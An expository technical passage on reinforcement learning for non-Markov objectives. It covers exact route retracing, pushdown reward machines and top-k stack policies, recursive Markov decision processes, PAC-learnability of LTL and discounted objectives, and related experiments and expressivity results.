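The last step divides by p, so p must be above 0. The chance of success is one third at p = 1/2, about 0.474 at p = 0.1 and about 0.497 at p = 0.01. It approaches one half as p shrinks but never reaches it, and at p = 0 it drops to 0 because the agent never gets to t. So no stationary policy is best.

We can also see directly why the limit is one half. The first count is the number of visits the agent makes to a up to its first choice of t. The second is the number it would make after that, up to its next choice of t, if it kept walking. The agent succeeds exactly when the second count is larger. Both counts have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger. A tie means failure, but ties become rarer as p shrinks.

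With discounting, a best p does exist, because long walks delay the reward. A run with n laps takes 4(n − 1) steps more than a run with one lap, so compared with a certain one-lap success, the policy earns

p(1 − p) / (1 − γ⁴(1 − p)²)

For γ = 0.9, this is largest at p ≈ 0.37, where it is about 0.32.

Researchers often consider only stationary policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by how they rank stationary policies. This restriction is meant to keep the results relevant to common algorithms such as Q-learning, which considers only stationary policies.

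A single bit that records whether the agent has reached the target removes the difficulty. At a, the agent goes to t if the bit is off and to s if it is on. Its trace is always s a t a s, so it succeeds every time.

One bit of memory is enough in any maze where moves never go wrong and some route can be retraced. The shortest such route visits no cell twice, since otherwise we could cut the loop out of both trips and get a shorter route. Each cell on the route therefore has one next cell and one previous cell. The agent moves to the next cell while the bit is off and to the previous cell once it is on.

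A designer who knew this route in advance could also simplify the checker to a finite automaton that accepts only that route, but it would reject every other correct run, including runs by an agent that is still exploring or has been pushed off course.

### What changes when moves can go wrong?

Suppose that at a, the agent moves in the wrong direction with probability 0.1. The number of laps is now partly a matter of luck, and the checker has to count them. The agent can still manage with one bit, by aiming for t on the way out and for s on the way home. Its chance of success is

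0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) × 0.9² + (0.1² × 0.9) × 0.9³ + … = 0.81 / 0.91 ≈ 0.89

On the way home, the agent should aim for s however many laps remain, so it doesn't need to know the number. It would need the number if it had to announce for itself that it had finished.

In the ring of four cells, one bit is no longer enough. Suppose each move leads to the wrong one of a cell's two neighbours with probability 0.1. An agent that aims for a may then reach t through b instead. It must go home through b, but it can't tell this from its bit. The best one-bit policy succeeds about 72 percent of the time. If the agent can also see the top symbol of the checker's stack, which records cells, it succeeds about 79 percent of the time.

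A policy that reads only the top symbol of the stack needs just a small table, but the stack still has to grow with the walk to store the symbols underneath. If the agent has to work without the checker, it needs its own record, and the pigeonhole argument then applies to the agent. With finitely many memory states, it cannot distinguish all outward walks, so it will go home the wrong way after some of them.

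Limited memory may reduce the probability of success only slightly, though. In the ring, an agent that aims for t whenever it is at a or b makes more than k laps only if it slips k times, which has probability 0.1ᵏ. An agent that can record only three laps therefore lowers its probability of success by at most 0.001.

### Why the outward choice doesn't depend on the stack

We can derive the 79 percent, and the fact that the top symbol is enough, by working out how each outward step affects the chance of a successful return. Suppose the checker records cells, gives a reward of 1 for success and ends the episode with no reward after a wrong step. Let r(d, c) be the highest probability with which any single action takes the agent from d to c.

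On the way home, an agent at d with c on top of the stack must enter c next. It should choose the action that achieves r(d, c), whatever lies below c. If the outward walk was c₀ c₁ … cₖ, with c₀ = s and cₖ = t, the agent therefore retraces it with probability

r(cₖ, cₖ₋₁) × … × r(c₂, c₁) × r(c₁, c₀)

Each factor depends on only one outward step, so we can account for it when the agent takes that step. The best route may be a detour. Suppose the direct route includes a step that the agent can reverse with probability 0.5, while a detour has four steps that it can reverse with probability 0.9 each. If everything else is certain, the detour is better because the agent can return along it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

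Now let V(c) be the highest probability of getting from c to t and then back to c through the same cells. V(t) is 1, and for every other cell

V(c) = max over actions x of Σ p(d | c, x) × r(d, c) × V(d)

where the sum is over all cells d that the agent might enter. For an agent that has reached c on its way out, the chance of completing the whole task is V(c) multiplied by the factors for the steps already on the stack. Those factors are the same whatever the agent does next, so they cannot change which action is best. The outward choice therefore depends only on the current cell.

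For the ring, V(a) and V(b) are equal by symmetry, and the equations become

V(a) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V(s)

V(s) = 0.9 × V(a)

The solution is V(a) ≈ 0.881 and V(s) ≈ 0.793, the 79 percent given above.

These equations also describe a finite decision process without a stack, where a step from c to d ends the run in failure with probability 1 − r(d, c) and the agent's only aim is to reach t. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis note in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time. For a 20×20 maze, the equations have 399 unknowns, one for each cell except t, even though the maze and the stack together have infinitely many states.

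With discounting, we multiply r(d, c) by γ², because each outward step adds two steps to the run, one out and one home. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

### How a penalty can make the agent count

The published maze machine gives −1 for a wrong move on the way home, and this can break the argument. Return to the corridor where moves from a go wrong with probability 0.1, and suppose the agent may also wait at s for as long as it likes. If it reaches t after n laps, its expected reward without discounting is

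0.9ⁿ − (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1

This is about 0.06 for six laps and −0.04 for seven. So an agent that has slipped back to s five times should try again, but after the sixth slip it should stay at s forever and collect 0. To decide, it has to know how many laps are on the stack, up to six.

Without the penalty, a long record multiplies the value of every option by the same number. With the penalty, a long record makes reaching t worse but leaves the value of waiting unchanged, so it can change which option is better. Adding a penalty to discourage mistakes can therefore increase the memory the best policy needs. This problem does not arise in a maze without slips, because the agent can always retrace its recorded cells.

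### Top-k policies and the test for them

Varricchione and colleagues need only a top-k policy with k = 1 for the maze. By the product argument, this is still enough when moves can go wrong, provided that wrong turns carry no penalty and the checker records what actually happened.

They also give a test for whether the top k stack symbols are enough in other tasks. We compute the value of every state of the combined process, including the whole stack, and group together the states that share an environment state, a machine state and the top k stack symbols. If all the states in each group have the same value and the same set of best actions, the best top-k policy does as well as the best full policy, which sees the whole stack. The combined process may be infinite, so they suggest limiting the stack, for example to the length of an episode.

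A task can fail this test even when a top-k policy is optimal, as the corridor with discounting shows. Suppose the agent is at a on its way home and the next cell on the stack is s. If this is the last lap, the next step earns the reward, so the state's value is 1. If one more lap remains after this one, the reward comes two steps later and the value is γ². The two states have the same top symbol and the same best action but different values, so the test fails for k = 1.

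The proof of the test requires only an optimal full policy whose actions do not depend on anything below the top k symbols. With discounting, it is therefore enough for each group to have an action that is best in all of its states. The corridor meets this weaker condition, since going to s is best in both states.

Either version of the test requires solving the problem that top-k policies are meant to avoid, so the test is more useful for finding a suitable k on small instances of a task. A k that passes on small instances may not work on larger ones.

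### PaintWorld, where deeper access helps

For some tasks, the agent needs to see further down the stack. In an appendix, Varricchione and colleagues describe a small environment called PaintWorld. Each episode begins with between one and five paint stains, chosen at random, and the stack holds one symbol for each stain. The agent requests between one and five units of soap at a time, and a request for i units carries a penalty of i/(i + 1). One large request therefore carries a smaller penalty than several small ones for the same total. Five units carry a penalty of 5/6 if requested together, but 5/2 if requested one by one. The best choice is a single request for exactly as many units as there are stains.

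An agent that sees only the top symbol knows that some paint remains, but not how much. Suppose all five numbers of stains are equally likely and unused soap does no further harm. This agent should then always request five units. An agent that sees the top k symbols can count the stains if there are fewer than k; otherwise it should request five units. The expected penalties are as follows.

| Symbols the agent can see | Lowest expected penalty |
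|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.710 |

For each value of k, Varricchione and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and tested it on every number of stains from one to five. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the one that saw all five reached the best possible result.

In PaintWorld, a single request has to cover everything on the stack, whereas each step of retracing depends on only one recorded cell. Retracing would be more like PaintWorld if the agent had to buy fuel for the whole return trip at the treasure, because the right amount would depend on the length of the route.

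### Finding a route on a known map

If the agent has a map and its moves never go wrong, planning is easy for every context-free objective. For the treasure task, a program can build a table of pairs of cells (c, d) such that the agent can walk from c to t and then on to d, with the second half undoing the moves of the first in reverse order:

1. The table starts with the pair (t, t).
2. Suppose (c′, d′) is in the table, a move leads from c to c′, and the opposite move leads from d′ to d. The program then adds (c, d).
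3. When it can add no more pairs, the task is possible exactly if (s, s) is in the table.

A map with n cells has at most n² pairs, so this ends quickly. Other grammars may have rules that join two parts end to end, such as P → Q R. The program must then combine a pair (c, d) for Q with a pair (d, e) for R, which gives n³ combinations to try. Deep (2022) gives n³ as the general bound on the running time and examines which context-free sets allow a faster algorithm. The question matters in program analysis because many problems there have this form.

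Barrett, Jacob and Marathe (1998) proved that finding a shortest path under a context-free constraint also takes only polynomial time. But if the path may not visit any place twice, they showed that the problem is NP-hard, even for simple regular constraints and complete grids, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Requiring a treasure hunter's outward route to be free of loops doesn't make its problem harder, because the shortest route that it can retrace never has a loop. If the route must also satisfy some other condition, however, removing a loop might violate that condition, so this argument no longer applies.

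### Playing against an opponent

Planning against an opponent is harder than planning against chance. Suppose an opponent decides where the agent ends up whenever a move can go wrong, and the agent has to succeed whatever the opponent does. Walukiewicz, in *Pushdown processes*, gave an exponential-time procedure for determining who wins a game played on the configurations of a machine with one stack. He also showed that the winning player has a strategy that uses just one stack.

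*Playing Pushdown Parity Games in a Hurry* (2012) explains how the procedure replaces the stack with predictions. When the machine adds a symbol to the stack, one player predicts the states in which the machine might later remove it. The other player can either accept the prediction, which makes the game jump ahead to one of those states, or challenge it and play on to test it. The game becomes finite because it needs to store only the current prediction instead of the whole stack, but the number of possible predictions is exponential.

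Lehtinen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Good-for-games ω-Pushdown Automata*, consider games with infinitely many moves in which an automaton with one stack decides who has won. Finding the winner is known to be EXPTIME-complete if the automaton is deterministic and undecidable if it is nondeterministic. EXPTIME-complete means that every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Lehtinen and Zimmermann identify a class in between, whose automata may be nondeterministic as long as the right choice at each point depends only on the trace so far. Finding the winner is no harder for this class than for deterministic automata, although the class can express more.

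A program can decide in polynomial time whether the agent can retrace its path against an opponent. The agent must avoid any outward action that could take it from c to a cell from which it cannot be certain of stepping straight back to c. The program deletes all such actions, then checks whether the agent can force its way to t with those that remain. The stack requires no complicated predictions here, because the machine removes c only when the agent enters c on its way home.

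### Recursive decision processes

A recursive Markov decision process combines chance with a stack. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced it in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* as a model of programs with procedures and random events. It consists of small decision processes, called components, that call one another and so build up a stack of unfinished calls. Each component has entries, where it starts, and exits, where it returns control to its caller.

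*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must reach a place without ever draining its battery. Each unit of charge gained is a call and each unit used is a return, so the stack's depth is the battery level.

Etessami and Yannakakis study the best probability of ending at a chosen exit. When components may have several exits, no algorithm can decide whether this probability is at least a given number or whether it is exactly 1, and no algorithm can even approximate it. With several exits, the way a call ends can affect what happens afterwards, so the agent's best action inside the call may depend on the whole stack.

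If every component has only one exit, the problem becomes decidable. The best probabilities are then solutions of polynomial equations. They may be irrational, but Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis showed how to approximate them to any precision in polynomial time. The agent can always achieve the best probability with a policy that ignores the stack and makes no random choices.

Retracing fits this easier case. We give each cell c except t a component, which begins when the agent is at c on its way out:

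- The agent takes a step. If it enters another cell d that is not t, the component for c calls the component for d.
- When that call ends, the agent is at d on its way home and tries to step back to c. If its first step led to t, it tries to step back from t to c without making a call.
- If it succeeds, the component for c ends at its only exit. A wrong step leads to a dead end.

V(c) is the best probability of reaching the exit, and the rules give the same equations as before. Each component here makes at most one call, so the equations are linear apart from the maximum, and linear programming is enough to solve them. In other processes with one exit, a component may make several calls in a row, so their equations can multiply unknown probabilities together.

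The −1 penalty means the task is not in this easier case. A failed return now has its own value, so each component needs a second exit for failure. The value of "failed" is always −1, while the value of "back at c" depends on how much of the route remains on the stack. Hahn and colleagues use the fact that these exit values are all the agent needs to know about the stack. In the corridor, a single number can therefore replace the lap count.

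Hahn and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether the best expected total reward in a general recursive process exceeds a given threshold, even if every run is sure to end. But with discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired, because rewards far in the future hardly matter. The threshold question remains undecidable because no approximation can settle it when the best value equals the threshold.

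Adding an LTL condition can make the problem undecidable even for processes with one exit. *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008) cites a proof that no algorithm can tell whether the agent can satisfy such a condition with probability 1 or only with a tiny probability, even when one of the two must be true.

Retracing avoids this obstacle as well. On a successful run, the way home is the reverse of the way out, so the outward walk alone determines whether the whole trace meets the condition. Suppose a finite automaton with q states checks the condition. On the way out, we keep track of two things:

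- the automaton's current state;
- for each of its q states, the state in which it would finish if it started there and read the recorded walk backwards.

There are at most q^(q+1) combinations of these. If we add them to the agent's cell, we get another finite decision process, which we can solve as before. A condition that needs two states, such as "enter a an even number of times on the way out", has at most eight combinations per cell.

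### Two context-free requirements at once

Two retracing requirements can be impossible to plan for, even on a known map without chance or an opponent. Imagine two robots, each in its own copy of the ring, and write 0 for a lap through a and 1 for a lap through b. Their instructions include a list of pairs of short routes, such as

(1, 101), (10, 00), (011, 11)

In each round on the way out, the robots choose a pair of routes from the list. The first robot walks the first route and the second robot walks the second. They can make any number of rounds, but at least one, and both reach their targets at the end of the last round. Each robot must then retrace its own route home, and the two must stay in step, always taking the same side of the ring and finishing together.

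They can do this only if their complete outward routes are identical. With the list above, they could use the first, third, second and third pairs, in that order. The first robot's route is then 1 011 10 011 and the second's is 101 11 00 11, and both spell 101110011.

Deciding whether this is possible for an arbitrary list is the Post correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. A finite automaton can check that the robots use the listed pairs and go home in step, and one stack can check either robot's return. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring both returns at once, which takes two separate memories. Varricchione and colleagues make a similar point about counters, two of which are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

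Unlike visibly pushdown requirements with the same tags, the robots' requirements cannot share a single stack. When one robot moves, the other's stack must stay unchanged, and one robot may have made more laps than the other at the end of a round.

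## Can agents learn such tasks by trial and error?

The planning methods in the previous section need a map and the probability of every slip. A learning agent starts with neither and has to learn them by acting. Whether a finite number of trials can guarantee a nearly optimal policy depends on how soon the outcome of a run becomes certain. This is a separate question from whether a finite automaton can recognise success. In experiments, agents have learned to retrace their routes through mazes of up to 20×20 cells, but in the larger mazes they succeeded only when their view of the checker's stack was limited to its top symbol.

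### What a finite number of trials can guarantee

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

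Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula meets this standard exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. "p holds for the first two steps" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach h" is not, because an agent that has not reached h by step H may still reach it later.

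The proof uses two environments with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g, has to reach h, and can never leave h or q. In one environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that keeps repeating the right action reaches h with probability 1, while one that keeps repeating the wrong action never reaches it.

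Until the agent has left g at least once, its experience is the same in both environments and it can only guess. The probability that N trials all leave it in g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the algorithm needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 trials if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of trials chosen in advance is enough for every p.

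The same pair of environments shows that "eventually always p", or F G p, is not PAC-learnable, even though a Büchi automaton can recognise it, which makes it regular. Yang and colleagues use this formula to describe the task of swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. Here p is a proposition, not the probability above. We label g and h with p and leave q without it. Every run eventually leaves g with probability 1, so a run satisfies F G p exactly when it ends in h.

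Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms for LTL on the two environments, with transition probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.001. As the probability fell, the number of trials needed for a 90 percent chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply. A designer can avoid this problem if they can guarantee a known minimum probability for every possible transition, because the number of trials can then depend on that minimum.

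We can adapt the argument to exact retracing without a deadline. Let g be the start and h the target, and suppose the step from h back to g always succeeds and there is also an action that waits at g. An agent that spends n steps at g before reaching h must spend n steps at g afterwards. With the right action, it eventually reaches h, returns to g and waits out the remaining steps, so it succeeds with probability 1. The wrong action leaves it in q. Again, no fixed number of trials is enough to tell the actions apart.

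A deadline removes this difficulty. If the agent must reach the target within H steps, the outcome is certain by position 2H, so the requirement is finitary and therefore PAC-learnable.

### How discounting changes the answer

A discount factor has a similar effect to a deadline. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider objectives that score each infinite run. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. If a program can also approximate the score to any chosen precision, then a program can calculate a suitable H for each ε.

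This covers discounted reward machines and the variant of LTL by Littman and colleagues in which temporal operators expire at random. The chance that all the operators in a formula expire together is the same at every step, so the probability that this hasn't yet happened shrinks towards 0, as does the influence of later steps.

The proof for reward machines relies on discounting and bounded rewards. Neither requires finite memory, so the argument extends to a pushdown reward machine. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for a correct return and 0 otherwise. Steps after the first H can then change the discounted total by at most γᴴ. For γ = 0.9, this is below 0.01 once H reaches 44. Discounted retracing is therefore PAC-learnable, although no finite automaton can recognise a correct return.

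All four combinations of regularity and learnability thus occur:

| | PAC-learnable | Not PAC-learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Retrace exactly, reaching the target within H steps | "Eventually always p" |
| Not regular | Retrace exactly for a discounted reward | Retrace exactly with no deadline and no discounting |

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. In a counterexample from Yang and colleagues, every run scores 1 except a b a a b a a a b …, in which the blocks of a's keep growing, and which scores 0. The objective is not continuous, because a run can follow this pattern for any number of steps, then depart from it and still score 1. If the agent can choose the labels, a policy that counts without limit could produce the pattern and score 0, although Yang and colleagues state that every policy scores 1, because producing the pattern takes infinite memory. The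 objective is still learnable, because every stationary policy scores 1 and the algorithm can output any of them.

These theorems give little indication of how many trials an agent needs in practice. The general proof treats each history of up to H steps as a separate state and then applies a known algorithm. With 25 cells, 4 actions and H = 20, there are more than 10⁴⁰ such histories.

Retracing needs far less experience than this, because the environment is Markov and only the reward depends on the path. Suppose that, for every cell and action, the agent's estimate of the probability of any set of next cells is off by at most η. Then under any policy, even one that uses the whole history, its estimate of the probability of any set of H-step runs is off by at most Hη. So the agent only needs good estimates for the 25 × 4 = 100 pairs of cell and action, and can then plan with the equations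 from the previous section. If it knows that moves never go wrong, one trial of each pair is enough.

### The single-treasure maze

Varricchione and colleagues tested agents that do not build a map. Their agents for the treasure task use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the new situation.

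All four agents see their own cell and the state of the machine that gives the rewards. They differ in how much else they see and in how they learn:

- One sees the top symbol of the stack of a pushdown reward machine.
- One sees the whole stack.
- One sees the counters of a counting reward automaton, which store the route as a number.
- One sees the same counters and also makes counterfactual updates, which apply each step in the maze to other possible counter values as well.

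The agents trained on mazes of three sizes, with ten test episodes at regular intervals. An episode ended when the agent finished, reached a maximum number of steps, or exceeded a limit on real time.

| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Whole stack | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Counters | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Counters with counterfactual updates | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

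Varricchione and colleagues attribute the top-symbol agent's success to its much smaller table, but the −1 for a wrong move also helps. On the way home, the top symbol determines which of the four moves avoids the penalty. If all estimates start at 0, and we ignore collisions with walls, which the machine records incorrectly, the estimate for a wrong move drops below 0 the first time the agent tries it and stays there. The estimate for the right move never drops below 0, because that move leads either to the reward or to another situation with a right move. Apart from deliberate exploration, the agent therefore makes at most three mistakes for each combination of cell and symbol, or 3 × 4 × 400 = 4,800 in a 20×20 maze.

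An agent that sees the whole stack has to repeat these mistakes on every new route, because each route is a new situation. A large open grid has billions of routes, so what the agent learns on one rarely helps on the next.

The experiment leaves out an informative baseline, an agent that sees its cell and the machine's state but no stack symbol. This top-k policy (k = 0) can solve any of these mazes, because one bit is enough when moves never fail. Its table would be even smaller, but it might be harder to learn, because while the outward route still varies, a move home that was right in one episode is wrong in the next.

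If this agent also solved the 20×20 maze, we would know that the top-symbol agent succeeded because of the small table and the machine's state; if it failed, we would know that the stack symbol makes learning easier. Without this baseline, the results show that seeing only the top symbol is better than seeing the whole stack, but not that the agent needs to see any of the stack.

### Why the counter agents did so badly

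The counter agents' results depend partly on how fast the program runs. The number for a route grows exponentially with the route's length, and so does the work the machine has to do at each step. Varricchione and colleagues think the limit on real time most likely ended these agents' episodes early.

A faster program would remove this handicap. The silent transitions are deterministic, so a program could calculate their combined result with multiplication and addition instead of carrying them out one by one. The plain counter agent would then have roughly the same information as the whole-stack agent, since each route would produce a different number, just as it produces a different stack. We should therefore expect it to do about as well, solving the 5×5 maze and failing on the others.

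Bester and colleagues adapted counterfactual updates from an algorithm for reward machines. Suppose the agent takes a step while the counter is at 3. The environment's response doesn't depend on the counter, so the program can also calculate the reward and the next counter value as if the counter had been at 0, 1, 2 or any other possible value. It then updates the table for all these cases. Bester and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

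The method works well when the counter has few possible values. In the version of the LetterEnv task used by Varricchione and colleagues, the agent visits a cell marked A until the mark changes to B, which happens with probability 1/2 at each visit. It must then visit a cell marked C as many times as it visited A. The agent visits A twice on average, and more than ten times in only one episode in 1,024. The top-symbol agent and the counter agent with counterfactual updates did best, although the latter's results varied more. The plain counter agent and the whole-stack agent improved only towards the end of training.

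In the maze, the same updates take a lot of computation because the counter has so many possible values. Bester and colleagues suggest updating only the values that have already occurred, but in a large maze almost every new route adds more values to update.

Varricchione and colleagues leave counterfactual updates for stacks to future research. Such updates are difficult for an agent that sees only the top symbol, because a program that simulates a different top symbol must also specify what lies beneath it. The symbol beneath becomes the new top symbol when the machine removes the first.

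Bester and colleagues compared their method with reward machines over 40 independent runs on a similar letter task, in which the agent must see A some number of times, then B and C, and then D as often as it saw A. A single counting automaton covered every possible number of A's, whereas the reward-machine methods needed a separate machine and policy for each number, and so more trials in total. The comparison shows the benefit of sharing what the agent learns across different counts, a benefit that would disappear if the designer needed only one known count.

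### Several treasures and longer delivery lists

A harder maze task tests whether an agent can return along one route while the machine still stores another. The agent finds a safe location, then looks for treasures. After each treasure, it must retrace its route to the safe location. Once it has found them all, it must retrace its original route back to the exit. One stack is enough, because the route from the exit stays at the bottom while the machine adds and removes the treasure routes above it.

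Varricchione and colleagues trained only the two stack agents on this task, because they expected the counters to grow too large. The top-symbol agent solved both the 10×10 and the 20×20 maze, and the whole-stack agent solved neither.

In the delivery task, a random event at the start of each episode determines which types of location the agent must visit, and in what order. The stack holds the remaining deliveries. Since the list never has more than eight items, a reward machine could also keep track of them, but it would need a state for every possible list of remaining deliveries.

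Besides ordinary Q-learning, Varricchione and colleagues tried a hierarchical method, in which one policy chooses the next subtask and others carry it out. With eight deliveries in both training and testing, three agents learned to complete the task consistently: the ordinary top-symbol agent and the hierarchical agents that saw one or two symbols. The hierarchical agent that saw two symbols learned fastest. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that it used the second symbol to plan ahead. This is plausible because several locations can have the same type, and the best one to visit depends on where the agent must go next.

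In a second test, the agents trained on four deliveries and then had to make eight. The hierarchical agents learned to do this consistently, while the ordinary ones improved but did not reach the same level. An agent that sees only the top symbol encounters few new situations when the list gets longer, because the machine stores the rest.

### A continuous task without a table

The last of these experiments uses neural networks because the agent's position can take any value, and a table can't list them all. In a version of WaterWorld, a simulation with moving balls, the agent must first touch eight balls numbered from 2 to 9. At each touch, the machine stores on its stack whether the number is even or odd. The agent must then touch a ball marked 0 for each "even" and a ball marked 1 for each "odd", in reverse order, until the stack is empty.

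Varricchione and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's choices in small steps. One agent saw the machine's state and top symbol. The other two saw neither, but one of them had a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. On a 17×17 map, the agent with the machine completed the task almost from the start of training. The recurrent agent improved, but its results remained erratic. On a 20×20 map, only the agent with the machine learned to complete the task, and it did so consistently from about the twentieth training episode.

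This comparison reflects a difference in information more than in learning algorithms. The agent with the machine can read off which ball to touch next, whereas the recurrent agent has to discover that the order matters and then remember it. Four of the numbers are even and four are odd, so there are only 70 possible orders of even and odd. An agent that always touched the even balls first would need to know only how many balls it had touched in each phase. Any ordinary recurrent network can store 70 cases, so the recurrent agent's difficulty must lie in learning what to remember.

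### Recursive Q-learning

In an algorithm called Recursive Q-learning, Hahn and colleagues replace the stack in the agent's table with the exit values from the previous section:

1. When the agent enters a component, the algorithm looks up its current estimate of the best value available after each exit.
2. It subtracts the smallest of these estimates from all of them, since adding the same amount to every exit does not change the best action.
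3. The agent uses the resulting list as part of its situation until it leaves the component.
4. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps the previous list on a stack and restores it afterwards.

The table version provably converges to the best values if every component has one exit, or if the process involves no chance. Both proofs require every policy to finish in a finite expected time and the agent to keep trying every action everywhere. They do not cover random processes whose components have several exits. But with discounting, a different method that first estimates the transition probabilities can PAC-learn the best value of any finite recursive process.

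In one experiment, an agent falls into a cave with infinitely many levels. It needs climbing gear to get out, and it can leave each level only at the spot where it fell. Traps near the gear may drop it to a deeper level. Climbing out therefore reverses the descent, one level at a time. Recursive Q-learning found the best strategy, which is to risk the traps, while ordinary Q-learning did not improve.

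Another experiment is closer to the treasure task. In a 3×3 grid, the agent must reach the centre by a sequence of moves that has even length and reads the same forwards and backwards. This differs from retracing, in which the second half consists of opposite moves. If the agent never hit a wall, the two halves would take it equally far in the same direction, so it would end an even number of rows and columns from its start. From any other cell, the centre is an odd number of rows or columns away, so the agent has to use the walls. From the middle of the western edge, for instance, it can go

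west, east, east, west

The agent hits the wall on its first move, goes through the centre to the eastern edge on the next two, and returns to the centre on the last.

The grid does not mark the midpoint of the sequence, so the agent has a special action to announce it. Hahn and colleagues trained neural-network versions of both algorithms ten times each. Recursive Q-learning converged to an optimal strategy, while ordinary Q-learning did not find a good one. As in WaterWorld, the agent that did worse lacked information, because it treated calls and returns as ordinary steps and had no record of the stack.

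### Can a neural network learn to reverse a string?

An agent retracing its route without access to the checker's stack would need to store the moves itself and recall them in reverse. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether neural networks can learn this kind of skill. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on inputs longer than any in training. In one task, the network reads a string built from two different symbols and must output it in reverse. The score is the proportion of correct symbols, so guessing scores about one half. The main results are from the best of ten training runs.

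On tasks that need at least a stack, only networks with a structured memory generalised to longer inputs. One such network has a built-in stack and learns when to add and remove items. Ordinary recurrent networks and Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, failed on tasks that no finite automaton can do. A recurrent network with memory cells, the kind used in the WaterWorld experiment, could handle those that need only counting. More training data did not help some networks, even though they could fit the training examples perfectly.

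Lack of memory does not explain these failures. A recurrent network with 100 units, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 3,200 bits of memory, which could in principle hold 1,600 moves at two bits each. The Transformers did not need to store the input, because they had access to the whole string while producing the output. To reverse a string of length n, they only had to copy the symbol at position n + 1 − i to position i. The networks evidently learned ways of solving the training examples that did not extend to longer strings.

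These results date from 2022 and concern networks trained from scratch on a single task, so they do not set a limit for current language models. A model that can run code can write a short program that reverses a string of any length the computer can hold. The program's memory does the same job as the stack in the treasure task, so the model itself does not have to store the string.

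## What follows for writing reward functions and training reward models?

A reward function can specify exact retracing only if the checker, the environment or the agent keeps a record of the outward route. A reward model learned from human judgements needs this record as much as a reward function written by hand. Markov rewards also fail on much easier tasks, but most of those need only a little extra memory.

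### Going round in the same direction

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, chosen from the stationary policies that make no random choices. In the more lenient of two versions, a reward captures the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every other policy. On DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

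The ring of four cells is small enough for a proof. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise from each cell, which gives 16 policies, and only "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" are acceptable. Both visit every cell, so if either is optimal from the start, it is optimal from everywhere. For any Markov reward, there are three cases:

- If both are optimal, then both moves are optimal in every cell. A policy that shuttles between s and a for ever is therefore optimal too.
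- If only "always clockwise" is optimal, then "always anticlockwise" can be improved by changing its move in some single cell. The improved policy mixes the two directions, so it is unacceptable, but it earns more than an acceptable one. The same argument works with the directions swapped.
- If neither is optimal, some unacceptable policy is.

The difficulty comes entirely from accepting either direction. A reward of 1 for each clockwise step captures "always clockwise", and a reward of 1 for each anticlockwise step captures "always anticlockwise". A reward machine with four states (start, clockwise, anticlockwise and failed) captures both at once, and LTL can also express the task.

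Retracing is harder in two ways. No finite number of machine states is enough, and neither of the two deterministic stationary policies in the corridor ever retraces its route, so the set of acceptable policies would be empty, which the definition excludes. Abel and colleagues also define tasks as rankings of fixed-length trajectories. We can state the retracing task in that form, but the three nine-label runs from the first section show that no Markov reward captures it.

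Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. A designer could use it to test whether a proposed addition to the state is enough for such a reward to exist.

Some limits remain even when the reward can depend on the whole route. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". This is about what the agent could do, so the trace of what it did doesn't determine whether it obeyed. If the map is known, a designer can list the cells the agent can return from and penalise all others. But no single reward works for every map, because adding a one-way door can change the list without changing the trace.

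### Comparing 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues say that one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The designer may choose a new specification for each environment, so needing a different formula for each maze does not make LTL less expressive under this definition.

LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other cannot, but neither advantage comes from memory:

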